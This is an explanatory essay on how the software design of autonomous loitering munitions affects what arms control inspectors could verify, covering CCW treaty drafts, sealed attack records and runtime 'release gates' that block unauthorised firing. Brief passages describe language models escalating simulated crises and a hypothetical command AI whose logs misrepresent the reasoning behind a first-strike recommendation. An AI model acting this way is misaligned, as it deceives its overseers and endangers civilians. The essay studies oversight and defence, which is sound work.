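# Does model architecture change what arms control inspectors could verify about military AI?

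## What inspectors would check, and three ways to build the system

An autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, can find, choose and attack a target without further action by an operator. Simple kinds have existed for decades, such as the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the 1990s that circles over an area and dives on radar transmitters. Governments have discussed limits on such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. As in earlier arms control, the parties to any resulting treaty would not trust one another, so each would want to check that the others were keeping to the limits.

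Most past agreements limited things that an inspector could count or measure, such as missiles, launchers and tanks. Software is harder to inspect. Two loitering munitions (drones that search an area and dive on a target) could come from the same production line, with the same wings, camera and warhead. One might dive only after an operator has approved the target, while the other dives on anything that resembles a military vehicle. The only difference between them is in a file that a technician could replace in minutes, and satellite photographs would not show it.

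Inspectors would therefore need to examine the software, or evidence about it, and its design might then matter. A person can read hand-written rules, but a trained neural network is a very long list of numbers, and reading it teaches almost nothing. Specialists disagree about how much this difference would help an inspector. Some think inspection before use is hopeless for any design. Others trust a small separate check on firing, targeting by explicit rules, or mathematical analysis of the networks.

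### Two meanings of "verification"

Diplomats use "verification" to mean gathering and judging evidence on whether a state keeps its treaty obligations (compliance verification). Computer scientists use it to mean mathematically proving that a program or model satisfies a precisely stated property (formal verification).

Suppose a program reads a munition's position and the time, and returns either "fire" or "hold". A tester can try a million positions and still miss the one that goes wrong, whereas a proof covers every possible input. The precise statement being proved is called the specification. For a rule against attacks outside an agreed area and period, the specification might be that whenever the program issues the fire command, the position reading lies inside polygon P and the clock reads between t₀ and t₁. The proof doesn't establish that the readings are correct. If an enemy feeds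 the munition a false satellite signal, the warhead can land in the wrong place even though the theorem remains true.

Verifying compliance means establishing whether a state obeys the treaty, and a proof about a program is not enough to establish that. A government could have a valid proof about one program and load a different one into its weapons, or it could comply without proving anything. A proof is evidence of compliance only if the proved property matches the treaty rule and the weapon runs the proved program. The inspector also needs enough access to be confident of both, and an armed force must have been willing to build its weapon with a proved program.

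In 1988, when the US Senate was considering the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, the American arms control negotiator Paul Nitze gave what became the standard test for how much verification is enough. Verification is effective if one side can detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of it. Inspectors can pass this test without catching every violation. They could miss one munition with altered software, for example, because it would not change the course of a war. Ten thousand altered munitions might be militarily significant, and inspectors could have much less time to detect them than they had with missiles. An illegal missile force took years to build, but a state that already owns ten thousand lawful munitions needs only the time it takes to load a file into each.

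### The rules now on the table

The most detailed rules governments have agreed on come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. States expand the treaty by adding protocols, one type of weapon at a time. The parties had instructed a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus, but did not specify whether the instrument would be binding. The group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026.

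Paragraph 25 of the report, which Aurel Sari quotes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), describes what the elements apply to. One or more weapons, together with the technology that works alongside them, form a lethal autonomous weapon system if the whole "is capable of" finding a target, choosing it and attacking it with deadly effect, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Hours before the adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that the description does not depend on a system's purpose or primary function, according to a United Nations transcript of the meeting. On that reading the test is capability, so a munition falls under the rules if its software could attack unaided, even if its owner always keeps an operator in charge. A weapon falls outside the rules if the people planning the attack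 have themselves picked the specific target, or a specific group such as one particular formation, but not if they have only named a class of targets from which the system picks.

This description applies to any kind of software, and the software need not be on the weapon itself. Sari notes that one sensor in a network may find the target, another node may confirm it and a third may carry out the attack, and that these roles may change between engagements. An inspector who opened a single drone might therefore not find the part of the system that chooses targets.

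The limits themselves took shape over several drafts. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December 2025 (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems), lists measures that states should take to keep human judgement and control:

- They should limit the scale of an operation, which includes the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that the system can undertake autonomously.
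- They should ensure that the system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning, meaning learning that continues while the weapon is in use.
- They should ensure that someone can deactivate the system in a timely manner, or that it can destroy or neutralise itself.
- They should keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

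Some of this changed before adoption. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the official documents, the adopted elements call for appropriate limits on scale, target types, duration and area, and for the ability to stop or neutralise the weapon where feasible. The restriction to military objects had been removed by July. On 3 September, in a session that appears in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair told delegates that the text now used "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. "Material" doesn't set a numerical threshold either, so an inspector would still need to know how large a change to a search area counts. On the last day, Türkiye declared that it understood the clause to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that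 a human had authorised beforehand.

The requirements of predictability and explainability, which the type of software would seem to affect most directly, met more resistance. The July draft required these systems to operate in a predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable way, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Some delegations objected that these were not agreed terms in the law of war, and the chair added text to explain what each meant in this context. Presenting the adopted report a week later, the chair said its risk measures rested on a requirement that the use and expected effects of a system "can be understood", according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That is weaker and vaguer than explainability, because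 an operator can understand that a munition will hit roughly one vehicle in a given valley without anyone being able to explain why it hit that particular one. The ICRC had also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict. By its account, which 日本時事新聞 reports, the ban had wide support but was left out of the final text.

The December draft has no provision for inspection. States review their own weapons for legality and investigate their own incidents internally. The closest provision to outside scrutiny is a voluntary exchange of practices on legal reviews, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. The chair's summary of the adopted report covers the definition, the law, human control, risk measures and accountability, but doesn't mention inspection. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share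 source code or training data, and no one in the meeting transcript contradicted this.

The December draft included a duty not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The chair removed that paragraph on 3 September, after delegations failed to agree on whether to use "shall" or "should", and Austria and Brazil regretted the loss. The deletion matters to inspectors because a ban on manufacture gives them something to look for in a factory or depot, while rules on use apply on the battlefield, where inspectors are unlikely to be present.

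The Review Conference of the convention, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, endorsed the elements but did not open treaty negotiations. It told the expert group to turn the elements into an instrument by consensus, leaving its legal nature open, and to recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report in 2028. The United States had argued for a non-binding document, while seven states including Austria, Brazil and Mexico wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition, though according to 日本時事新聞 the conference's final document does not name the objectors. Three weeks earlier, 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee to move to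 negotiations, and five, including the United States and Russia, had voted against.

### Five rules for one munition

So there is no treaty, and the agreed elements are too vague for inspectors to check compliance. "Appropriate" limits on duration could mean ten minutes or ten days. To see whether architecture makes a difference, this section supposes that a future treaty imposed five specific rules on a loitering munition. Three of them make what the expert group wrote more precise, and the other two include demands that the group did not accept.

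One of those demands comes from the Red Cross, which proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. In its working paper, the Red Cross argues that it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not endanger civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also wanted to limit autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects can change use within a day, as when a bus carries troops in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon.

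The other, older demand comes from Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who in 2013 proposed compliance measures for a ban on autonomous weapons. They wanted a human to decide on every attack and to leave sealed records that inspectors could examine afterwards.

| Rule | What it requires | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| R1, place and time | The munition attacks only inside the area and the time window that the commander has set | Expert group |
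| R2, number of attacks | The munitions on one mission together make no more attacks than the commander has authorised | Expert group: explicit in the December 2025 draft |
| R3, type of target | The munition attacks only objects of listed military types, and never a person | List of types: expert group. Ban on targeting persons: Red Cross |
| R4, human approval | A human operator approves each attack on a particular target before it happens | Gubrud and Altmann |
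| R5, fixed parameters | The system never changes its own area, time window, target list or other mission parameters | Expert group, without the qualifier "significantly" or "material" |

R2 would have no effect on a single munition, which destroys itself when it attacks. It has some effect when a commander launches six munitions and authorises two attacks, because the six then have to keep a shared count of attacks.

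R4 is the furthest from anything that governments have accepted. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which would leave room for a human to set the mission and then stop supervising it. In the last week the order of the words changed to "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the older wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to another United Nations transcript. Even this was more than the United States had wanted. In March 2026 its delegation refused the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. Türkiye insisted that the references to control do not require constant direct human control in every phase of use.

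A munition that physically could not fire without an operator's approval for each attack might not count as an autonomous weapon under paragraph 25. One that normally waits for approval but could fire without it would count, because the paragraph's description depends on what a weapon can do. R4 is therefore close to the boundary of what counts as an autonomous weapon, and which side a given munition falls on may depend on a few lines of software.

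A duty to provide for deactivation would add a stop command or a timer, and an inspector could treat it much like R1.

### From one image to one firing decision

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own factors, adds up the results, and passes the sum on if it is positive:

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

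The factors w₁ to wₙ and the constant b are the weights. Engineers set them with a training program rather than by hand. The program runs the network on examples, measures its errors, and repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the errors. A network may have millions or billions of weights, and usually no single one stands for "tank" or "boundary". ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report on autonomous weapons, contrasts earlier rule-based weapon software with trained models, whose decision rules emerge from training and whose performance can drop without warning outside the conditions they were trained for.

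Weights and ordinary program code are both data in a file, so an inspector can take a cryptographic hash of either. A hash is a short string computed from the data that does not reveal the data, and it changes if even one weight among a billion changes. Comparing hashes can therefore help show that two files are the same, but it does not show whether either file obeys R1.

In a hypothetical case, a munition is flying over a valley at dusk. The commander has authorised its group to make at most two attacks on mobile air-defence launchers, within a rectangle of ten kilometres by six, until 21:00. At 20:46 the munition's infrared camera picks up a long vehicle with a raised arm, half under some trees. It could be a launcher or a lorry with a crane.

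In an end-to-end neural system, trained networks turn sensor data into actions with no hand-written decision step in between. A frame from a 640 by 512 pixel camera, for example, enters as 327,680 brightness values. The munition's position, the time, the limits of the mission, the attack count and any approval message enter as further numbers. Layers of multiplication and addition turn these inputs into two numbers, say 0.2 for "keep searching" and 0.8 for "attack". The munition carries out the action with the larger number.

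The rectangle enters this calculation only as a few more numbers. If the munition attacks only inside it, that is because training penalised attacks outside it, and the resulting tendency is spread across the weights. Even an inspector with complete access would find no line of code that makes the munition hold fire outside the rectangle. The operator's approval is likewise one input among several hundred thousand, and nothing in the structure guarantees that the network will output "keep searching" without it. Part of R5 is easier to verify. If the munition cannot write to the memory that holds the weights and the mission parameters, it cannot learn in flight or change its rectangle, though it might still attack outside it.

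A neurosymbolic system uses networks to interpret the sensor data, and then explicit symbols and logic take part in the decision. The same frame goes into a network whose output is a set of scores: 0.91 for "launcher", 0.07 for "crane lorry", 0.02 for everything else. A hand-written threshold of 0.9 turns the first score into a plain statement, "this vehicle is a launcher", which is now either true or false. Such a statement is a perception predicate: a yes-or-no statement about the world whose value comes from sensors and usually from a neural network. "A person is present" would be another. The predicate then goes into a rule that a programmer wrote:

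attack(v) if launcher(v) and inside(v, area) and time < 21:00 and attacks_made < 2 and approved(v)

Anyone who knows the notation can read this and see that at 21:01 the answer becomes no. The symbolic part may also do more than apply one rule, such as ranking several vehicles or planning a search route, in which case there is more to read. But it relies on the network to judge whether a vehicle is a launcher, and it is much harder to state what makes "launcher(v)" true than to write it in a rule. If the vehicle is a crane lorry and the network has scored it wrongly, the rule still yields "attack" once the other conditions hold, and the only faulty step is the one that no one can read.

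In a rule-constrained system, any decision-maker, neural or not, must pass a fixed hand-written check before it can act. If this munition uses the end-to-end network described earlier, the network's output of 0.8 for "attack" only sends a request to the release gate, the fixed check that permits or blocks the command to fire. The gate compares the position from the navigation receiver with the stored rectangle, the clock with 21:00, and the attack count with two. It also checks for an operator's approval message with a valid code for this target. If any check fails, the gate blocks the command, whatever the network's output was. To cover R5, the designers store the mission parameters in memory that the network cannot alter.

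For R1, R2, R4 and R5, the gate can work from instruments, a counter, messages and stored values. R3 is the exception, because no instrument on board measures "launcher". The gate can require a label of the right type, but the label has to come from a classifier, most likely another neural network, and a crane lorry mislabelled as a launcher would pass. The operator who approves the attack under R4 may spot the crane in the picture, but that safeguard needs a working radio link. According to ARI's report, places where communications fail are among those where autonomy is most useful to an army.

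The three designs overlap. "End-to-end" and "neurosymbolic" describe how the decision-maker works internally, while "rule-constrained" describes what stands between the decision-maker and the warhead, so a munition can be both neurosymbolic and rule-constrained. Real weapons also use different designs for different components. A plausible loitering munition has a neural network to detect vehicles, conventional hand-written code to steer, a short list of rules to choose among targets, and a safety circuit that keeps the warhead inert until the drone is well away from its launcher. An inspector would learn little from such a weapon's category and would do better to ask which component enforces each of R1 to R5.

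## The case that no design can be verified before use

Knowing which component enforces each rule helps an inspector only if that component is still in the munition during an attack. Several arms control specialists doubt that anyone could be sure of this, whatever the design. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, consider a remotely controlled drone that can already find, follow and rank targets and needs a human only to order the attack. Making it fully autonomous could be as simple as flipping a switch in the software. They call verifying that no such switch exists "virtually impossible", and they also expect that states would find the attempt far too intrusive.

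They don't defend the word "impossible" at any length, but it is easy to argue for. One demonstration can prove that a munition can attack unaided, but to prove that it can't, an inspector has to rule out every route through the software that ends in a fire command, including a leftover test mode or a hidden response to one particular radio message.

Eleven years later, Altmann (2024) added in *Verification Is Possible* that even if an army opened its control program to inspectors and they found nothing wrong, it could upload a modified version soon after they left. This is true of any design. Suppose inspectors examine three munitions at a depot on Monday. The first uses an end-to-end network, and they learn almost nothing from it. The second is neurosymbolic, and they read its attack rule and find it sound. The third has a release gate, and they check a proof that the gate blocks every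 attack after 21:00. On Tuesday a technician loads new files into all three, and Monday's findings no longer apply.

Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, reach much the same view from the history of arms control. They expect inspections to remain a weak option until states find a technical way to deal with updates.

Nuclear treaties gave inspectors something physical to measure, such as the neutrons that distinguished a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Any trained expert could check the result against an agreed standard. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that AI offers no counterpart. The nearest candidate is interpretability research, which tries to break trained networks into parts people can understand, but they judge it too immature to give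 evidence that all experts would accept. They also see a parallel with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no formal verification after decades of negotiation. Governments and private companies around the world can do biological research, and most of it also has peaceful uses. Fujimoto and Benz think military AI is probably even harder to verify, because software is intangible and changes quickly. But they raise the parallel as an objection to their own position, which is that AI researchers should help build the missing tools.

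Some of these arguments apply to more systems than others. Much of Fujimoto and Benz's evidence comes from large language models that escalated simulated international crises, but inspectors could read a rule that compares a clock with 21:00 without any interpretability research. "Virtually impossible" also looks too strong for a munition in which every fire command has to pass through one small component. Neither point answers the objection about replacing the software, which would apply even to a program that inspectors understood completely.

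One alternative is to ban something visible. Gubrud and Altmann note that a ban on all armed vehicles without a crew would be straightforward to verify, and inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and mountings under the wings. But by Altmann's count around 40 countries already own armed drones, and they will not give them up soon. Another is to watch for development programmes. Gubrud and Altmann expected militarily potent autonomous weapons to need testing on a scale that is difficult to hide. That may still be true of the most advanced systems, though hobbyists have since built autonomous sentry guns that fire paintballs. Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking each attack afterwards instead of inspecting the weapon's software.

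### Sealing the record of an attack

Their scheme puts recorders at both ends of the radio link, at the operator's console and on the weapon. At each end, the state keeps a "black box", as Altmann calls it, which holds the full record. Beside it is a "glass box", whose hardware and software are open to examination and which stores only the time and a hash of the record.

The console's record contains the video and other data that the operator saw, a camera view of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands that the console received. It also contains codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. These codes might come from physical keys that the two must keep with them, and the weapon will not work without the keys. When the operator orders an attack, the glass box computes a hash of the part of the record leading up to that order and stores the hash with the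 time. Gubrud and Altmann call the hash and time together a use of force identifier.

The glass box on the weapon detects the shot, stores the time of firing and a hash of the weapon's own data, and receives a copy of the console's identifier by radio. Inspectors from a treaty body periodically copy the data in the glass boxes and check that the boxes work and that the host has installed them properly. A thief who broke into the treaty body's database would find only meaningless strings. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, the treaty body picks an attack, at random or because it has doubts, and asks the state for the full record. It then computes the hash again from that record and compares it with the stored one.

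The scheme is easiest to follow with a weapon that survives its own attack, so suppose the aircraft over the valley is a reusable drone carrying a small missile.

| Time | Event | What the boxes store |
|---|---|---|
| 20:46:10 | The long vehicle with the raised arm appears on the operator's screen | Console black box: the video, from here on |
| 20:47:02 | The operator selects the vehicle | Console black box: the selection and both identity codes |
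| 20:47:20 | The operator orders the attack | Console glass box: 20:47:20 and a hash beginning 7c1e |
| 20:47:22 | The missile leaves the drone | Drone's glass box: 20:47:22 and a hash of the drone's data |
| 20:47:23 | The console's identifier arrives by radio | Drone's glass box: a copy of 20:47:20 and 7c1e |

Inspectors copy the identifiers three weeks later, and the following spring the treaty body asks for the record. If the vehicle was a crane lorry and the host has since pasted a launcher into a few frames of video, the hash of the altered record will not match the copied identifier, which begins with 7c1e. If the host has deleted the record, the treaty body will have an identifier but no record to compare with it. If the drone fired by itself at 20:47:05 and the startled operator pressed the button at 20:47:20, the shot will have an earlier time than the order that supposedly caused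 it.

To forge a record that fits the old hash, a host would have to find a different message with the same hash. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) gives the figures for a related scheme, in which North Korea would hand over a sealed list of its nuclear sites and open it one site at a time. With a sound hash function of n bits, finding a different message that fits an existing hash takes about 2ⁿ attempts by brute force, while finding any two messages that share a hash takes only about 2^(n/2). The smaller number applies if a host prepares an honest and a dishonest record of the same attack before sealing either, but for a 256-bit hash it is still 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

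Hash functions sometimes fail. Researchers have produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older standard. Philippe and colleagues therefore suggest combining several functions, so that the combination resists such collisions as long as one of them does. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a design that pairs an American hash standard with a Russian one, so that neither country has to rely on the other's standard.

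Two further devices from the nuclear proposals would strengthen the glass box. An outside party can supply a fresh random number for the host to include in each record, which proves that the host sealed the record after that number existed. The host can also include the previous hash in each new one:

hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and hₙ is the hash for attack n. To remove the fourth attack from a series of ten, the host would have to change the hash of every later attack, and the treaty body may already hold those hashes.

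None of this ensures that the original record is true. A host could feed staged video into the console before the glass box seals it, or attack with a drone that it never registered. Perry concedes that any such system "relies on accurate underlying data". A state has some reason to keep an accurate inventory of its nuclear warheads, because with a false one it might lose track of a warhead. According to Altmann, armed forces also routinely record their remotely controlled attacks. But a false video of one attack would not endanger its owner in the same way. Altmann lists cheating and countermeasures against it among the problems that still need systematic study.

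The state also has to hand the record over. Altmann expects that it would, to demonstrate its compliance, but the treaty body first has to ask. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand inspections at short notice when they suspect a violation, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that nobody has ever carried one out. Random selection would help, because a request would then not imply an accusation. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS contains no requirement to keep such records.

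### Weapons that do not come back

A loitering munition destroys its glass box when it explodes. Altmann proposes that the munition send its data to the control station before impact, and that the station compute and store both hashes. In the valley example, the operator would approve the strike at 20:47:20, and the munition would have to transmit its data before impact at, say, 20:47:41.

This saves the data but loses an independent record. With the reusable drone, records from two devices in different places had to match on the order of events, and one of those devices was present when the missile was launched. With the munition, both hashes come from the same station, which has only the data the munition's software sent it. Altmann acknowledges that rules for weapons that destroy themselves have yet to be worked out.

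The authors say less about lost radio links. They reply that the copy of the console's identifier on the weapon proves that the two were in contact at the time of the attack, but they do not explain what to conclude if the copy is missing. Under R4, a munition that loses contact before approval has to hold fire, so an attack without the copy looks like a violation. But jamming could also cut the link in the seconds between a lawful order and the arrival of the copy. The console would still hold a time-stamped order, but nothing would show that the order had reached the weapon, and a host that had broken the rule could blame the jamming. Inspectors would lose more evidence if the weapon were a loitering munition, because its own data also travels by radio.

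Inspectors are left with evidence the host doesn't control. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, proposes to infer autonomy from how drones behave in battle and from their remains. If a drone responds far faster than a person could, a computer probably made the decision. Hundreds of drones attacking together are also unlikely to each have an operator. Drones following pre-programmed satellite navigation routes could look similar, so Kallenborn looks for swarms that adapt as events unfold. This proposal is compatible with Altmann's, which would treat the same signs as grounds for requesting records.

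Kallenborn's other source of evidence is wreckage, which is plentiful because Ukraine and Russia have both fielded more than a million drones and lose them in large numbers. Investigators can recover flight logs, images and video, and examine the parts. A drone with no means of receiving commands very probably operated autonomously. Kallenborn also thinks the absence of a specialised AI chip would be strong evidence against autonomy, but that inference is weaker because the Harpy operated autonomously without one in the 1990s.

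Kallenborn concedes that investigators can often get reference copies of the software in commercial drones, but not in military ones. Military drones may also have strong encryption, or destroy themselves to protect secret technology. A loitering munition destroys itself whenever it works properly, so investigators are left with duds and the ones that defenders shot down. Even an intact wreck might not show whether the munition waited for approval. The munition in the valley would have both a radio receiver and a chip for recognising vehicles in either case.

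### How the five rules fare

Gubrud and Altmann designed their scheme for R4, human approval, and it works best for that rule. If the boxes were working and the host did not stage the record, the record shows that someone gave an order before the weapon fired. But Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and an officer could lend a colleague the key.

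Their own standard also requires much more than an order. The commander must have enough information to tell combatants from civilians and to weigh the expected harm, without relying on a machine's assessment or on data that a machine has already processed. If the information is insufficient, the commander must hold fire. A record can give some evidence of whether this standard was met, because it would show whether the screen displayed a plain picture or a box labelled "launcher, 0.91", and that the operator had 70 seconds to look at it. An operator who approved thirty such boxes in a minute was presumably not judging each one. But an operator may also watch a screen for 70 seconds without judging what it shows, and the video of the hands would look the same.

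For R3, the type of target, the record contains a picture of the actual vehicle, which no inspection before use could provide. A panel of experts could argue about whether the raised arm belonged to a launcher or a crane. They might not agree if the picture was taken in infrared at dusk, with the vehicle half under trees, and the picture would not show a person sitting in the cab. The hash would prove that the host had sealed this picture, but it would not help the experts identify what the picture showed.

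The time limit in R1 is easy to check against the time stamps. The crater shows where the warhead landed, but investigators would need the commander's original rectangle to check the area limit. R2 requires a complete count. Chained records would make it hard to drop an attack from the list, but an attack by a munition without a glass box would never appear on it. The scheme has no specific provision for R5. A host could, however, seal the mission parameters at take-off and again at the moment of attack, and any difference would then need an explanation.

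A more general weakness of checks after use is that they come late. Altmann expects months to pass before the treaty body sees a record, and if the violator has won the war by then, the check fails Nitze's test. Kallenborn accepts that such checks will not completely deter autonomous weapons, but hopes they will support norms and deter the most egregious uses. The checks also can't detect a capability that a state never uses, because a munition in a depot produces no attack record, and capability is what matters under paragraph 25.

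### Does architecture return through the logs?

The console's glass box works the same way whether the munition contains an end-to-end network, a neurosymbolic system or a release gate, so the design does not affect whether inspectors can confirm that a human gave an order. The design matters more when investigators want to know why an attack went wrong.

Suppose the munition has hit a crane lorry. The end-to-end network's log consists of its inputs, which are the camera's brightness values and some other numbers, and its two output scores. The neurosymbolic system can log every condition in its rule: launcher score 0.91 against a threshold of 0.9, position inside the area, time 20:47, no earlier attacks, approval received. An investigator can see at once that the label was wrong and the other conditions held. A release gate can log its own checks in the same way.

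Investigators could still learn something from the end-to-end network if the host gave them its weights. They could rerun it on the recorded inputs, then remove the approval message and see whether it would have attacked anyway. That would be quite good evidence about R4, but the host would have to hand over the network itself, which reveals much more than a few lines of logged conditions. So explicit decision steps do give an inspector more evidence, and they let the host keep more secret.

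But an inspector also has to trust the log. Fujimoto and Benz describe a hypothetical nuclear command system whose logs show every authentication in order, although those authentications play no part in the reasoning that leads the model to recommend a first strike. A hand-written rule is less exposed to this problem because the software can log the same values it used to apply the rule. A dishonest host could still load a version that writes "approval received" every time, so software replacement is as much a problem for verifying the log as for verifying the weapon.

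Gubrud and Altmann avoid this by keeping the glass box separate from the weapon's own software. They allow the box to detect a shot either independently or from a signal sent by the weapon, but only independent detection would be safe against a change to the weapon's software. Inspectors would also have to confirm, before any attack, that the box was working and the host had installed it properly. The scheme therefore depends on verifying one small part of the weapon before use. If inspectors can trust a small open device to record every shot, they might also be able to trust one that prevents a shot.

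## The case for a small, separate check on weapon release

A small device on the line to the detonator could block any shot that breaks the rules, and an inspector who trusted the device would not need to understand the neural network. Whether the network was excellent, badly trained or malicious by design, it could send a request to attack but could not set off the warhead alone.

### Open zones and closed zones

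Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, turned this idea into a method of inspection. A drone consists of subsystems for sensing, navigation, communication, targeting and firing, which often run separate programs coordinated by an operating system. Mittelsteadt wants inspectors to look only at the subsystems that matter for the rule. Many experts had treated a weapon as one indivisible object, which means an inspector has to read all of its software, because any unread part might hide a program that controls the trigger. Armies are unlikely to allow such a full inspection.

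The parties to a treaty would divide each weapon into quarantine zones, which are closed to inspectors, and verification zones, which are open to them. A quarantine zone can hold the operating system, secret sensor processing and any amount of AI, and inspectors assume that it contains an AI whether or not it does. In a verification zone, inspectors can read the code, examine the hardware and trace where the zone's instructions come from. If a function can receive controlling instructions from a quarantine zone, inspectors assume that an AI could control it. They can conclude that no AI controls a function if its instructions come only from verification zones that contain no AI.

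Mittelsteadt's example is a military drone that must not use force without a human decision. The fuel management system is irrelevant to that rule, so it stays closed to inspectors, while the subsystem that releases the weapon is open to them. An inspector checks whether that subsystem contains any AI, then traces each of its inputs back to the source. The drone passes if every instruction comes from the operator through open components. If an instruction can come from a closed targeting computer, the inspector cannot clear the drone, even if that computer is harmless.

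The simplest way to keep the zones apart is to have no wire between them. Where they need to communicate, Mittelsteadt puts a checkpoint between them, an interface that rejects instructions from unauthorised sources. This deliberate bottleneck may slow the weapon down, but it gives inspectors one place to look, and its code could be short enough to understand. Mittelsteadt's "centaur checkpoint" would also be selective, letting a navigation AI send coordinates to the weapon but stopping the same AI from sending "fire".

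The scheme also protects secrets, because states would know in advance which zones were open and would keep their best technology out of them. They could still compete on the technology they kept in the closed zones.

All of this assumes that a weapon's subsystems can be separated, which isn't true if an end-to-end network issues the firing command itself. In the munition over the valley, recognising the vehicle, choosing it and deciding to fire are all parts of one calculation. If its result goes straight to the detonator, there is no useful way to divide the munition into open and closed zones. Putting the network in a closed zone makes the munition fail inspection, because the firing command then comes from a closed zone. If the network is in an open zone, the inspector gets millions of weights and still can't tell whether the munition waits for approval. Tracing the command to its source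 doesn't help either, because it leads back to both the operator and the camera.

With a release gate between the network and the detonator, the camera and the network can stay closed to inspectors. Inspectors would need access only to the gate, the instruments and receiver that feed it, and the line from the gate to the detonator. The network needs no retraining, and replacing it with a neurosymbolic decision-maker would not change the inspection.

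### What the gate has to be

Computer security researchers call such a component a "reference monitor". *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described it as checking every attempt by a program to reach protected data. Programs must be unable to bypass or alter the monitor, and it must be small enough for people to analyse completely.

In a munition, meeting the ban on bypasses depends mostly on the wiring. A test connector left over from the factory could provide a second route to the detonator. So could a mechanical fuse that triggers on impact, unless the gate also controls whether that fuse is armed. The ban on alteration means the network's computer must not be able to change the gate's software or the mission parameters that R5 protects. The size limit is easy to meet at first, because the gate only compares a few numbers and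 checks a code, but it gets harder to meet with each added feature.

Engineers of aircraft and robots use a related arrangement called runtime assurance. In its classic form, the Simplex architecture, a complex controller that nobody can fully verify operates the vehicle while a simple, trusted one stands by. A monitor hands control to the simple one when the vehicle gets close to the edge of its safe range. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend this for vehicles that contain large AI models, because formally verifying the models directly scales badly. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, find the same pattern in guidance and research on nuclear power, aviation and space, although they have an interest in it because their company builds such a system. They also give a good reason not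 to base the decision on the network's own confidence, which is that a network can be confidently wrong in conditions it wasn't trained on.

The fallback is usually the hard part of runtime assurance. An aircraft has to stay in the air, so the monitor must switch to the simple controller early enough for it to recover. Weapon release is an easier case because none of R1 to R5 ever requires an attack, so the gate can refuse at any moment without breaking a rule.

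Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Engineers compute a shield from a formal specification and a model of the surroundings. The shield sits between the program and its surroundings and removes or replaces any action that would break the specification, during training, in use or both. A good shield also looks ahead and blocks actions that are harmless now but would make a later violation unavoidable. The release gate is a very simple shield with one action to block, but it also needs to look ahead a little.

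### Proving the gate for one munition

For the munition over the valley, the specification is:

release → inside(p, A) ∧ t₀ ≤ t ≤ t₁ ∧ c < N ∧ valid(m)

The arrow means "implies" and ∧ means "and". Here p is the position reading, A the rectangle, t the clock reading, and t₀ and t₁ the start and end of the authorised period. The number of attacks already made is c, the number authorised is N, and m is the approval message. The gate computes:

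release = request ∧ inside(p, A) ∧ t₀ ≤ t ≤ t₁ ∧ c < N ∧ valid(m)

The network contributes only the request, which is either 0 or 1. If the request is 0, release is 0, and the specification requires nothing. If the request is 1, release can be 1 only when the other four conditions are true, which is what the specification requires. The theorem therefore holds for any network, including a random one or one that the host has trained to cheat. The proof doesn't depend on the weights, so retraining the network doesn't require a new proof.

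This is trivial on paper, and most of the work is in the code. If the request arrives as a message, the network might send unexpected bytes, such as an overlong message that overwrites adjacent memory. Hackers break into ordinary computers this way. The proof then has to cover every possible sequence of bytes, unless the designers make the request a single wire that is either on or off. Checking the approval is more work, because the gate has to recompute an authentication code from the message and a secret key and compare it with the one that came with the message. Researchers have proved a program correct for one standard method of doing this. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the program has 407 lines of code and the proof has 14,400 lines.

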